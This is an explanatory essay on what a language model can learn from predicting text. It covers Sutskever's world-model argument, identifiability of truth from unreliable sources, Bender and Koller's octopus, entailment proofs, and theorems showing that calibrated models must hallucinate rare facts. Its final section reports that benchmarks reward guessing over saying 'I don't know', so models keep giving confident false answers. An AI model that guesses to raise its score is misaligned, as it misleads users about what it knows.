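# When a training corpus does not contain the answer a predictor must learn

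## The argument that predicting text requires understanding

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems are built on language models. Developers make one by feeding a neural network an enormous body of writing, called the corpus, and adjusting the network until its predictions improve. They don't enter facts about chemistry or French history by hand, so if the finished model can answer questions about either, it is mostly because those facts helped it predict what people had written.

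An optimistic argument about how far this procedure can go became prominent in 2023. It holds that text carries traces of the world in which people wrote it, so a program can predict text very well only if it models that world, including parts that the writers themselves understood poorly. Critics reply that a model of text is a model of what people write, which often differs from what is true. Much of the dispute depends on details of the training.

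### From next-token prediction to an assistant

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the corpus, the network receives the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training software then looks up the token that came next and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. The loss is zero if that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

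A predictor is any model that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Suppose one is given "The capital of Australia is" and puts 0.7 on "Canberra", the correct answer, and 0.3 on "Sydney", which many people believe is the capital. If the document continues with "Canberra", the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If it continues with "Sydney", the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. The software then calculates how each adjustable number in the network contributed to the loss and nudges it in the direction that would have reduced the loss. This calculation depends only on which word came next in the document, not on which city is the capital.

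Developers call this stage pretraining, and a large model processes trillions of tokens during it. The result is a program that continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Turning it into an assistant takes a second stage, post-training. Part of this is more prediction, on examples of good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and the software makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from people indirectly. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that human feedback trains a reward function, which then scores the answers.

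Sutskever described a newer variant in a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). The model works on a problem for thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps. A grader marks only the finished solution, and that mark is the training signal for every step. The grader can supply information that the corpus lacks, so a limit on what pretraining can teach does not necessarily limit the finished system.

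Between its input and its final probabilities, a network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, in successive layers. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, describe these layers as forming more and more complex representations of the data, but add that the content of those representations is often obscure. Occasionally an activation has an obvious meaning. Sutskever recalled one such case in a public talk with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, which Thompson (2023) published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. Before the first GPT model, OpenAI researchers trained a small network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and they found a single unit inside it that tracked whether the review was favourable.

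Where no single unit is so easy to read, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and learns to output some property of the text, such as its sentiment or whether a statement in it is true. If a probe works well on new examples, the information is present in the network. Researchers need further experiments to determine whether the network uses that information.

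### Text as a projection of the world

Sutskever gave the argument its best-known form in the talk with Huang, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. Predicting text well amounts to compressing it, because better predictions reduce the number of bits needed to record the text. Compression depends on finding regularities, and the regularities of text come from the people who wrote it and the situations they were in. A network can at first lower its loss by learning easy patterns, such as which words tend to sit next to each other, but to lower it further, it has to learn patterns that depend on what the text is about. Sutskever said that the network then learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", and he described the text as "a projection of the world".

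His illustration is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to announce the criminal's name, which is the next word to predict. With ten suspects, a predictor that has learned only how names behave in sentences can do little better than give each a probability of 0.1, for a loss of about 2.3. A predictor that has pieced the clues together might give the culprit a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. Because training reduces loss, it favors the predictor that can solve the crime.

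Sutskever applied the same reasoning to information that text seems badly suited to convey. A network that has never received an image can still place red closer to orange than to blue, because visual information slowly makes its way into text and there is a great deal of text. He preferred to describe this as an exchange rate between text and sight, with trillions of words making up for what a person learns by looking. The comparison works well for colours, but it assumes that the information reaches the text at all. If a fact made no difference to what anybody wrote, more text will not help a network learn it.

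Patel suggested to Sutskever that next-token prediction might match human performance but never exceed it. Sutskever disagreed, saying that one could ask a good enough network what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. When Patel asked where the network would get that insight, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. He argued that a network that had learned how thoughts, feelings and ideas give rise to what ordinary people do could extrapolate to an imaginary person with more of the relevant qualities. He expected this to work to a decent degree, though not indefinitely.

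This is a much bolder claim than the one about the novel. The novel's last page names the culprit, so the loss corrects the network if it guesses wrong. The corpus contains no record of what the imaginary sage would say, so pretraining never checks the extrapolation. The extrapolation may still succeed, but only experiments can show how often it does.

By November 2025 Sutskever was running his own company and had become more reserved about pretraining. He told Patel that its strengths were the amount of data and not having to think hard about which data to include. He also said that the supply is finite, that it is very difficult to tell how a model relies on the data, and that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows far less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that the models make. Sutskever now described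 the corpus as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". He may not have meant anything by adding "by people", but it matters that people write the text, because whatever they failed to notice or decided to keep to themselves may never be in it.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) gives a better reason to doubt that human ability sets a ceiling. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he observes that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a predictor that reads the product first has to factor it. Similarly, scientists write a results section after running the experiment, and reporters write the news after the day's events, but a predictor has to foresee what happened, and the better it does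 so, the lower its loss.

Human mistakes fit the same pattern. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes they will make, and who acts out those mistakes on stage. Her performance contains the mistakes, but that does not mean she is equally prone to them.

Yudkowsky also wrote that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Readers objected that a task's difficulty depends on how well one has to perform it, and that near-perfect prediction of what reaches the human retina would also be extraordinarily difficult. We also can't infer from the minimum of a loss function how close any real network will come to it, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT will not factor large numbers. In the discussion, he accepted a narrower claim, that the objective continues to favour improvement after a model reaches human level. This claim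 is correct, and it is enough to refute the idea of a built-in human ceiling.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that next-token prediction shaped the network but does not describe what goes on inside it. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, though a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction. He also cites work at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents the position within the line as a point on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and it compares positions by rotating such curves. This refutes the objection that a next-token predictor by definition only manipulates word statistics, but it leaves open whether the network tracks the truth on any particular question, since line breaks are themselves features of text.

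### What an ideal predictor converges to

Suppose that pretraining went perfectly, with unlimited text from the same sources as the corpus and a network able to represent any pattern in it. Write p(x | c) for the frequency with which token x follows the context c in that text, and q(x | c) for the probability that the predictor gives it. The average loss in context c is then

−Σ p(x | c) ln q(x | c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

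The first term on the right, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no predictor can reduce it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the predictor's distribution q and the text's distribution p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The ideal predictor therefore converges to the distribution of text given the context, and the distribution of facts does not appear in the formula.

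In the Australian example, suppose that 70 per cent of the documents that begin the sentence in a given way continue with "Canberra" and 30 per cent with "Sydney". A predictor that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. One that puts 0.99 on "Canberra" and 0.01 on "Sydney" has an average loss of 1.39, more than twice as high, even though it is more nearly right about Australia's capital. The first predictor is calibrated, because the continuations to which it gives a probability of 0.3 do follow 30 per cent of the time, but this calibration is about which word comes next in the documents, not which city is the capital.

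This is less damaging to Sutskever's argument than it may appear, because the most likely next word depends on the context. "Canberra" follows almost every time in an encyclopaedia entry, but less often in the transcript of a pub quiz. A predictor that has to do well on both is likely to benefit from representing the right answer and, separately, what the writer probably believes, much as the actress does. Its activations may then encode the truth even where its most probable output is wrong. But representing the truth improves prediction only where the truth makes some difference to the text. If everyone who writes about a subject makes the same error, and nothing else they write reveals it, a network that represents the correct answer will not have a lower loss.

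A corpus depends on both the world and the reporting process, which is everything that determines what gets written, including who writes, what they know, what they leave out and what they want. Inferring facts about the world from the text requires assumptions about that process, and there are formal conditions under which this inference succeeds.

The formula also doesn't specify a best prediction for contexts that never occur. For these, p(x | c) is undefined, every q does equally well, and the output depends on how the particular network generalises. Contexts involving Sutskever's imaginary sage are of this kind.

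Post-training can change what the model reports. In Thompson's transcript, Sutskever says that being a truthful assistant is a different task from continuing a random piece of internet text, and requires additional training. He also says that OpenAI at the time used this stage to communicate what people want from the model, not to teach it new knowledge. On that account, post-training can get the model to report the true answer only if the model already learned in pretraining how to tell which answer is true.

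### Models as a means of transmitting culture

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues reject the idea that language models are on the way to understanding the world for themselves. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) proposed that the models are best seen as cultural technologies, which help people pass on what they already have, whereas children also innovate. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea by comparing the models with print, libraries and markets. A market price compresses information about production into one usable number and loses most of the detail, and large models do something similar to the corpus. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

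Farrell and colleagues hold that large models, unlike people, do not perceive a changing world, act on it, or revise their beliefs as evidence comes in. In their view, the models reproduce the probabilities of sequences, are most accurate in situations that are common in the training data, and produce confident falsehoods because they have "no conception of truth and falsity".

The training objective is not enough to justify that last phrase. A network trained on Amazon reviews represented sentiment in its activations even though sentiment was not part of its objective, so a model might represent truth in the same way. Whether it does is an empirical question. The contrast with people is better supported for pretraining, because a child who doubts what adults say can go and look, while a network in pretraining only receives more text.

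The economist Tyler Cowen pressed Gopnik on this in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded that October, before the AI proofs of 2026. Cowen said that models trained to reason were already proving theorems and making small discoveries that nobody had put on the internet. Gopnik replied that the models had picked up the patterns of human reasoning along with all the other patterns, and were reproducing those steps in new settings. She said she would be impressed by a model that discovered something new about the world by designing experiments. Cowen replied that models were already doing this in biology.

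Gopnik concedes a good deal in her reply, because a model that can apply a valid pattern of reasoning to new premises can reach conclusions that are both true and new, however it learned the pattern. Her demand for experiments is harder to meet from text alone, because an experiment provides information that the corpus may not contain in any form.

A corpus might hold every document about a murder that the police never solved, from witness statements to gossip. A perfect predictor could continue each document as its author would have, including any wrong accusations. The clues might point to one person when put together, as they do in the novel, or they might fit two people equally well. Unlike the novel, the corpus has no last page to correct a wrong guess. For which questions, then, does a perfect predictor of the text still not have the answer?

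## When text determines the truth and when it does not

A perfect predictor has learned only the frequencies of text, so nobody can extract more from it than those frequencies reveal. Statisticians would ask whether the answer to a question is identifiable, meaning roughly that only one answer fits the data.

Let W stand for the state of the world, R for the reporting process, and P(T) for the distribution of text that the two produce together. Different pairs of W and R can produce the same P(T). For example, the 70 to 30 split between "Canberra" and "Sydney" would appear if Canberra is the capital and 70 per cent of writers know it, or if Sydney is the capital and only 30 per cent do.

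Let f(W) be the answer to a question about the world. The answer is identifiable under a set of assumptions if all pairs (W, R) that the assumptions allow and that yield the same P(T) also give the same f(W). In the example, the answer becomes identifiable if we assume that most writers are right about capitals, but the counts of "Canberra" and "Sydney" can't confirm that assumption. Other text can help, because a population of writers who were wrong about the capital would also have to be wrong about where the parliament sits and where the embassies are. But using that text requires an assumption about what those writers know.

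Questions about the world fall into four kinds:

- Writers state the answer reliably. Thousands of textbooks give the boiling point of water at sea level, and we need only assume that textbooks are usually right about such things.
- Writers state the answer unreliably, but the pattern of their statements gives it away. Several witnesses to an accident may each get some details wrong, and someone who compares their accounts can often work out what happened.
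- Nobody has written the answer, but it follows from what people did write. Two biographies may give two dates of birth without anyone ever having remarked which of the two people was older.
- The text leaves the answer undetermined, as when the evidence in an unsolved murder fits two suspects equally well.

Even when the text determines an answer, finding it may take too much computation, as with the prime factors of a very large number. A network may also give the right answer when the text does not determine it, because the way the network generalises happens to favour the true world over others consistent with the text. That preference acts as an extra assumption for which the text provides no evidence.

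### Estimating reliability from agreement

Unreliable statements can reveal the truth even to someone who has no correct answers to compare them with. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from patient records that contain measurement errors, even when nobody has the true responses. Their procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates how often each observer departs from them, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates converge.

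A simplified case shows where the information comes from. The true answers to a long list of yes-or-no questions are coded +1 or −1, and both are equally likely. Three sources answer every question, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one source doesn't make a mistake by another on the same question more or less likely. Each source's score s is the share of questions it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, which gives scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

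We can't compute these scores directly without the truth, but we can compute how often two sources agree. Define their agreement score as the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. When errors are independent, the agreement score is the product of the two sources' own scores, so the three pairs have agreement scores of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A little algebra then isolates the first source:

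s₁² = (s₁s₂)(s₁s₃) / (s₂s₃) = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

The first source's score is therefore either 0.8 or −0.8. Whichever it is, the agreement scores fix the other two.

| Source | Accuracy if the sources are mostly right | Accuracy if they are mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Both columns predict exactly the same frequency for every combination of answers, so collecting more text will never show which column is right. If all three sources say yes, the probability that yes is correct is about 0.99 under one column and about 0.01 under the other. From the text, we can learn almost everything about the sources' relative reliability and sort the answers into two groups, but we can't learn which group is true. The same ambiguity affects probes that researchers train without labels to separate true statements from false ones.

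The outside information that settles such an ambiguity, called an anchor, can be very small. Suppose we verify one answer independently and find that all three sources got it right. Sources with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 all get a question right about 50 per cent of the time, while sources with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 do so 0.6 per cent of the time. That one verified answer favours the higher accuracies by 84 to 1. Knowing in advance that yes is the correct answer to, say, 70 per cent of the questions would also settle the ambiguity, because mostly accurate sources would then say yes more often than no. In everyday life we rarely notice that we need an anchor because we assume that people are right more often than wrong, which is reasonable for street names but less so for what the books in a medieval library say about the causes of disease.

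No such small correction is available when the errors have a common cause. Suppose that, on some questions, the second and third sources rely on the same faulty almanac. Their accuracies are still 0.8 and 0.7, but both are now wrong on 12 per cent of questions instead of the 6 per cent that independence would give. Their agreement score rises from 0.24 to 0.48. The same algebra counts this extra agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it puts the first source's accuracy at 0.78 instead of 0.9 and the second's at 0.92 instead of 0.8, and the best source no longer ranks first.

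With only three sources, we can't tell from the agreement scores whether two of them share errors. A fourth source would help because four accuracies would then have to account for six agreement scores, so a pair that agreed unusually often could stand out. But if every source copies from the same almanac and makes its own independent copying errors, all the scores fit perfectly, and the method recovers what the almanac said, including its errors. The method therefore handles scattered errors, which differ from writer to writer, but fails on shared errors, which many writers make in the same way. This distinction matters just as much in experiments that train language models on contradictory text.

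### When the majority is wrong

Dawid and Skene's approach needs the same sources to answer many questions. On a single question, we have only a count of votes, and most voters may share an error. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found that one extra piece of information can sometimes identify the correct answer. They asked people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others would answer. Their rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call "surprisingly popular".

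One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because Philadelphia is large and historic, but the capital is Harrisburg. To see how the rule works, suppose that 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 60 per cent say yes when it is not. Yes wins in both cases, so the majority vote does not show which case is true. People who know both percentages, but not which case is true, will predict a yes vote between 60 and 90 per cent. The actual yes vote is 60 per cent, below their predictions, so the correct answer, no, is surprisingly popular.

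Asking people how confident they are does not, in general, make it possible to infer the correct answer from their votes. Prelec and colleagues show this with two invented cases. In both, two thirds of the voters say yes with a confidence of 2/3, and the remaining third say no with a confidence of 5/6. The voters are ideal reasoners who use their evidence correctly, yet the correct answer is no in the first case and yes in the second. The cases differ in what people believed before they got their private evidence, and in how likely that evidence was under each possible answer. Since the votes and confidences are the same in both cases, no method that uses only those data can identify the correct answer.

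Voters' predictions distinguish the two cases. Ideal voters predict on average that about 81 per cent will say yes in the first case and about 42 per cent in the second. The actual figure is 67 per cent in both, so it is lower than predicted in the first case and higher than predicted in the second.

The guarantee that the surprisingly popular answer is correct assumes that people share the same background beliefs, understand how votes would split in each possible world, draw their evidence independently given the true answer, and report honestly. Real respondents don't fully meet these assumptions, and the rule's improvement over majority vote varied. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors across 490 questions, with a reduction of 48 per cent on state capitals but only 14 per cent on a set of general knowledge questions. The rule also can't create evidence, so its answer may be false if nobody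 in the group has heard of Harrisburg or if the available evidence is misleading.

Dishonest reports can undermine attempts to infer the truth from what people say. Riley (2015), in *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds*, considers three judges of a debate between Harvard students and prison inmates. Each judge has a 40 per cent chance of favouring Harvard when Harvard is better, and a 90 per cent chance of favouring the inmates when they are better. Comparing the votes with honest predictions of how the other judges will vote raises the chance of a correct decision from 0.66 under majority vote to 0.75. But a judge who wants a favourite to win can predict that everybody else will vote the other way, which makes any support for the favourite look surprising. If all three judges do this, the decision is the same as under majority vote. Writers with ulterior motives can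 similarly undermine an inference from their text.

In ordinary writing, people sometimes mention what they think others believe, which is similar to answering a survey of predictions. For example, people who know that Canberra is Australia's capital sometimes add that many others think it is Sydney, but those who believe it is Sydney have little reason to say that many others think it is Canberra. In principle, a predictor could use this asymmetry to represent the truth separately from the consensus. Prelec and colleagues' experiments involved people answering questions, so they don't show that language models do this.

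### Learning what words refer to

Everything so far assumes that the learner knows what the sources' statements mean. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn this, because a corpus contains only "form", the observable marks of language. They define "meaning" as the relation between those marks and what people intend to communicate with them, and these intentions are about something outside language.

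Bender and Koller's argument is best known for its octopus thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. One day it cuts the cable and replies in B's place. It handles small talk successfully. When A describes a new coconut catapult, it answers with general praise, as B had often done in similar exchanges, and A finds the reply sensible. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus fails here because it has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything in the world.

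In "Climbing towards NLU", Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They think it absurd to expect success, since source code does not include instructions for how a computer should execute it.

The argument combines two claims that need separate treatment. One, about reference, is that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. This is close to the case of the three sources. The octopus may have learned precisely how "coconut", "rope" and "mango" relate to one another, as we learned the relative reliability of the sources, and still have nothing that connects the words to objects. This is a serious difficulty for a system trained on text alone, though a few labelled photographs might remove much of it. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning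 from text combined with suitable data of other kinds.

The other claim is that the octopus's replies would eventually go wrong. I am less ready to accept this one, because a predictor trained on survival manuals has seen far more about bears than two islanders would ever send over a cable.

 

Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text does not matter, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That follows only if the predictor memorises. One that generalises from the relations among words may give good advice about sticks and bears that no document contains. Potts, Icard and colleagues similarly concluded in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that scepticism about future models' understanding may be premature, since they knew of no definitive reason why such models must fail.

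Bender and Koller also observe that A has to make sense of the octopus's replies. This is often good enough for someone asking a chatbot a question. The person already knows what a coconut is, so the answer is useful if its sentences relate correctly to one another and to the question. Whether text determines those relations is a narrower problem that mathematics can address.

### Proofs about meaning

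Programmers often write tests into their code, such as a line asserting that x equals 3 after an earlier line has set it to 3. Because these assertions usually hold, they carry information about what the code does. Bender and Koller accept this, but say that a learner needs some prior ability to recognise and interpret the tests. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, examined what a learner with that ability could learn from assertions. Their hypothetical learner can check any number of times whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It must then represent each expression well enough to judge equality in any context without further checks.

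If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in plain arithmetic, the learner can succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, and uses that string's position as the expression's meaning. Two expressions then have equal values exactly when they have the same position.

Text may not determine the truth when a language has variables. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small languages in which programs check whether a number n is less than M. The value of M is fixed within each language but hidden from the learner, and it may be infinite. Suppose the learner has tried values of n up to a million, and the check has always come out true. M could be infinite or 1,000,001. The check on n = 2,000,000 would be true in the first case and false in the second, but the learner cannot tell which case it is in. However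 many values it tries before stopping, M could still be a finite number larger than all of them.

This obstacle differs from the sign ambiguity because a complete, infinite list of answers would reveal M. The meaning is therefore identifiable, but no finite number of questions is guaranteed to find it. The standard is also severe, because a single error on an enormous number counts as failure. If n has a known maximum, the learner can find the relevant cut-off quickly by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold there. The proof rules out a learner that perfectly understands every language of this kind from assertions, but it does not rule out one that is right about every number anyone is likely to write.

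A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reached a more hopeful result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* by assuming more about the speakers. They studied entailment. Sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every possible situation where x is true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the other way round.

In the simplest model, speakers choose with equal probability among all the sentences they believe. If p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, then for these speakers x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx). Someone who has said "I have two cats" is as likely to continue with "I have a cat" as to repeat the first sentence, because the second is true whenever the first is. Someone who has said "I have a cat" may have only one, so "I have two cats" is a less likely continuation than a repetition.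 A learner who knows nothing about cats could therefore discover the entailment by comparing frequencies.

Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers try to be informative without saying more than they need to, and Merrill and colleagues turned this into a formula in which a sentence becomes more probable as it conveys more information and less probable as it gets longer or more complex. With $ marking the end of a text, their test for entailment is

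p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

The right-hand side measures how willing a speaker is to repeat y instead of stopping, where the repetition conveys nothing. If the speaker is equally willing to add y after x, then y conveys nothing there either, which suggests that x already implied it. The equation can also hold when x and y nearly contradict each other, an exception noted in a later correction.

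The speakers in these proofs say what they believe, and their beliefs can be false. If everyone who wrote a corpus thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the corpus would still show that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" entails "Australia has a capital". A predictor can therefore learn what sentences mean without learning which of them are true.

Merrill and colleagues also prove a general version that doesn't depend on Grice. Text determines a relation such as entailment if, whenever two candidate interpretations of a language disagree about the relation, at least one text has a different probability under each. This is the definition of identifiability, applied to interpretations of a language instead of states of the world. The theorem doesn't give a procedure for finding the relation, and there may not be a practical one. Even with the explicit test for Gricean speakers,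 estimating the probabilities by counting would take roughly 10¹⁰ sentences for sentences of four words, about as much text as went into GPT-3, and 10¹⁷ for sentences of ten words. A neural network can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that it would do so accurately for immediate repetitions, which rarely occur in training.

### Testing the theory on real models

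In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on several families of language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The models' probabilities separated entailed pairs from the rest imperfectly but well above chance, and models that predicted text better generally separated them better. The theory predicts that speakers avoid sentences that follow from what they have just said, but on the broad collections the models gave such sentences higher probabilities.

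The likely cause of the reversal is the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that followed logically from the five before them. Depending on the source, these made up between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of the sentences examined. They estimate that speakers who avoid redundancy would produce such sentences less than once in 10,000. People repeat themselves for emphasis. One restaurant reviewer, for example, complained about a lemon in a beer and then added that it was not an orange but a lemon. People also sum up, and they state the conclusion of an argument after giving the premises. Allowing for repetition did not explain the reversal. Allowing for explanations might, though Merrill and colleagues offer only a preliminary account and note that errors in the models' probabilities could also be responsible.

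So the text did contain information about entailment, and the models had learned some of it, even though the theory of how it got there was wrong. But Merrill and colleagues needed labelled pairs to discover that the test ran backwards. With only the probabilities, they could have divided the sentence pairs into two groups, but they would have been wrong about which group contained the entailments. Reversing the test for every pair would not have been enough either, because the original direction was correct for sentences built around "and" and "or".

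## Facts that are written rarely or never

Most people's birthdays appear in no public document. A language model must still make a prediction, because its probabilities for the next token must add up to one. If a document begins "Jane Doe was born on", the model spreads its probability over dates even if its corpus never mentioned Jane Doe. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

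"I don't know" would have been a better answer, but a predictor can learn little from a corpus about when to give it. An obituary writer who can't find a date of birth usually leaves it out and doesn't mention having looked. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) examined the effect by training a small model only on Classical Chinese, with no post-training. They measured its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is higher for text the model predicts less well. Perplexity averaged 31 on real historical events and 75 on invented ones, and reached 133 when a real event included a fictional deed, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying at his imperial examination.

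The model's probabilities therefore separated real history from invented history, but its answers did not reflect this. It expressed ignorance in 8.3 per cent of its answers to familiar kinds of question and only 3.5 per cent of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues call the difference only suggestive, because it comes from successive snapshots of one training run. They explain that the model had learned a form of politeness from the old histories, in which ministers often say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident reply.

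### Calibration and facts that appear once

A calibrated predictor's probabilities match how often the predicted text occurs, as with the 70 to 30 split between "Canberra" and "Sydney". A weather forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated, so calibration doesn't require much skill. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply the idea to whole statements, since people can word the same fact in many ways. If a model is calibrated, the statements it generates with probability z have an average frequency of z in the text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because, if a group of statements had too much total probability, scaling it down would reduce the loss.

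Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays or what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other text. Even if every sentence in the corpus is true, a calibrated model will generate falsehoods about such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in the corpus.

We can use the number of facts that appear only once in a corpus to estimate how much the corpus is missing, even though a network could memorise every one of them. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose that a corpus contains 100 million statements of somebody's birthday, and that 20 million of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the corpus. If we set aside one statement at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the rest of the corpus lacks that person's birthday.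 A new statement from the same sources is in almost the same position, so it too has about a 20 per cent chance of giving a birthday that the corpus lacks.

A calibrated model must therefore put about 20 per cent of its probability on birthday statements that it has never seen. If it put none there, statements to which it gave zero probability would make up a fifth of all new ones. But nothing in the corpus shows which of the 365 dates is right for an unseen person, so 364/365 of that probability goes to false statements.

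Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, E is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. In the birthday example, this gives 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ. A perfectly calibrated model would be wrong about at least 18 per cent of birthdays, provided that people ask about each person as often as the corpus mentions them. For the capitals of countries, which all appear many times, s is close to zero and the formula sets no minimum.

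These errors follow from a more general result about classification in the same work. The classifier is given a mixture of half true statements from the text and half random false ones, and it labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/M, where M is the number of possible falsehoods. The model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the classifier's. Each falsehood that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/M in the model but makes up only 1/(2M) of the mixture, so it adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. The truths that the classifier rejects all have low probabilities in the model. A calibrated model gives low-probability statements as much total probability as they have in the text, and since falsehoods greatly outnumber truths, most of that probability falls on falsehoods. This is why pretrained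 models rarely misspell words, which are easy to classify, but often invent birthdays.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models that predict each item in a list of film facts from the item before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The hallucination rate rose only about half as much as the share of such facts, which is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration also rose. They then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40 per cent without reducing accuracy, though the cut was statistically significant in only six of eight configurations.

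Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that gives weight to statements outside its corpus will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. A larger corpus does not prevent this. To avoid hallucinating, the model has to repeat what it has seen or abstain.

One of those assumptions is that, given the corpus, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers but false for many other things that nobody has written down. When two biographies together reveal which person was older, for example, the true statement about their relative ages is more likely than the false one. Kalai and Vempala make the same exception for arithmetic, saying that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate that 572 is greater than 120,523. Unlike an arbitrary fact, a fact that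 follows from others may be derivable even if the corpus never states it.

### Why models still guess after post-training

The theorem applies to models straight out of pretraining. It doesn't cover a system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Such a system never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

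Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining guesses partly on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than one that abstains. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

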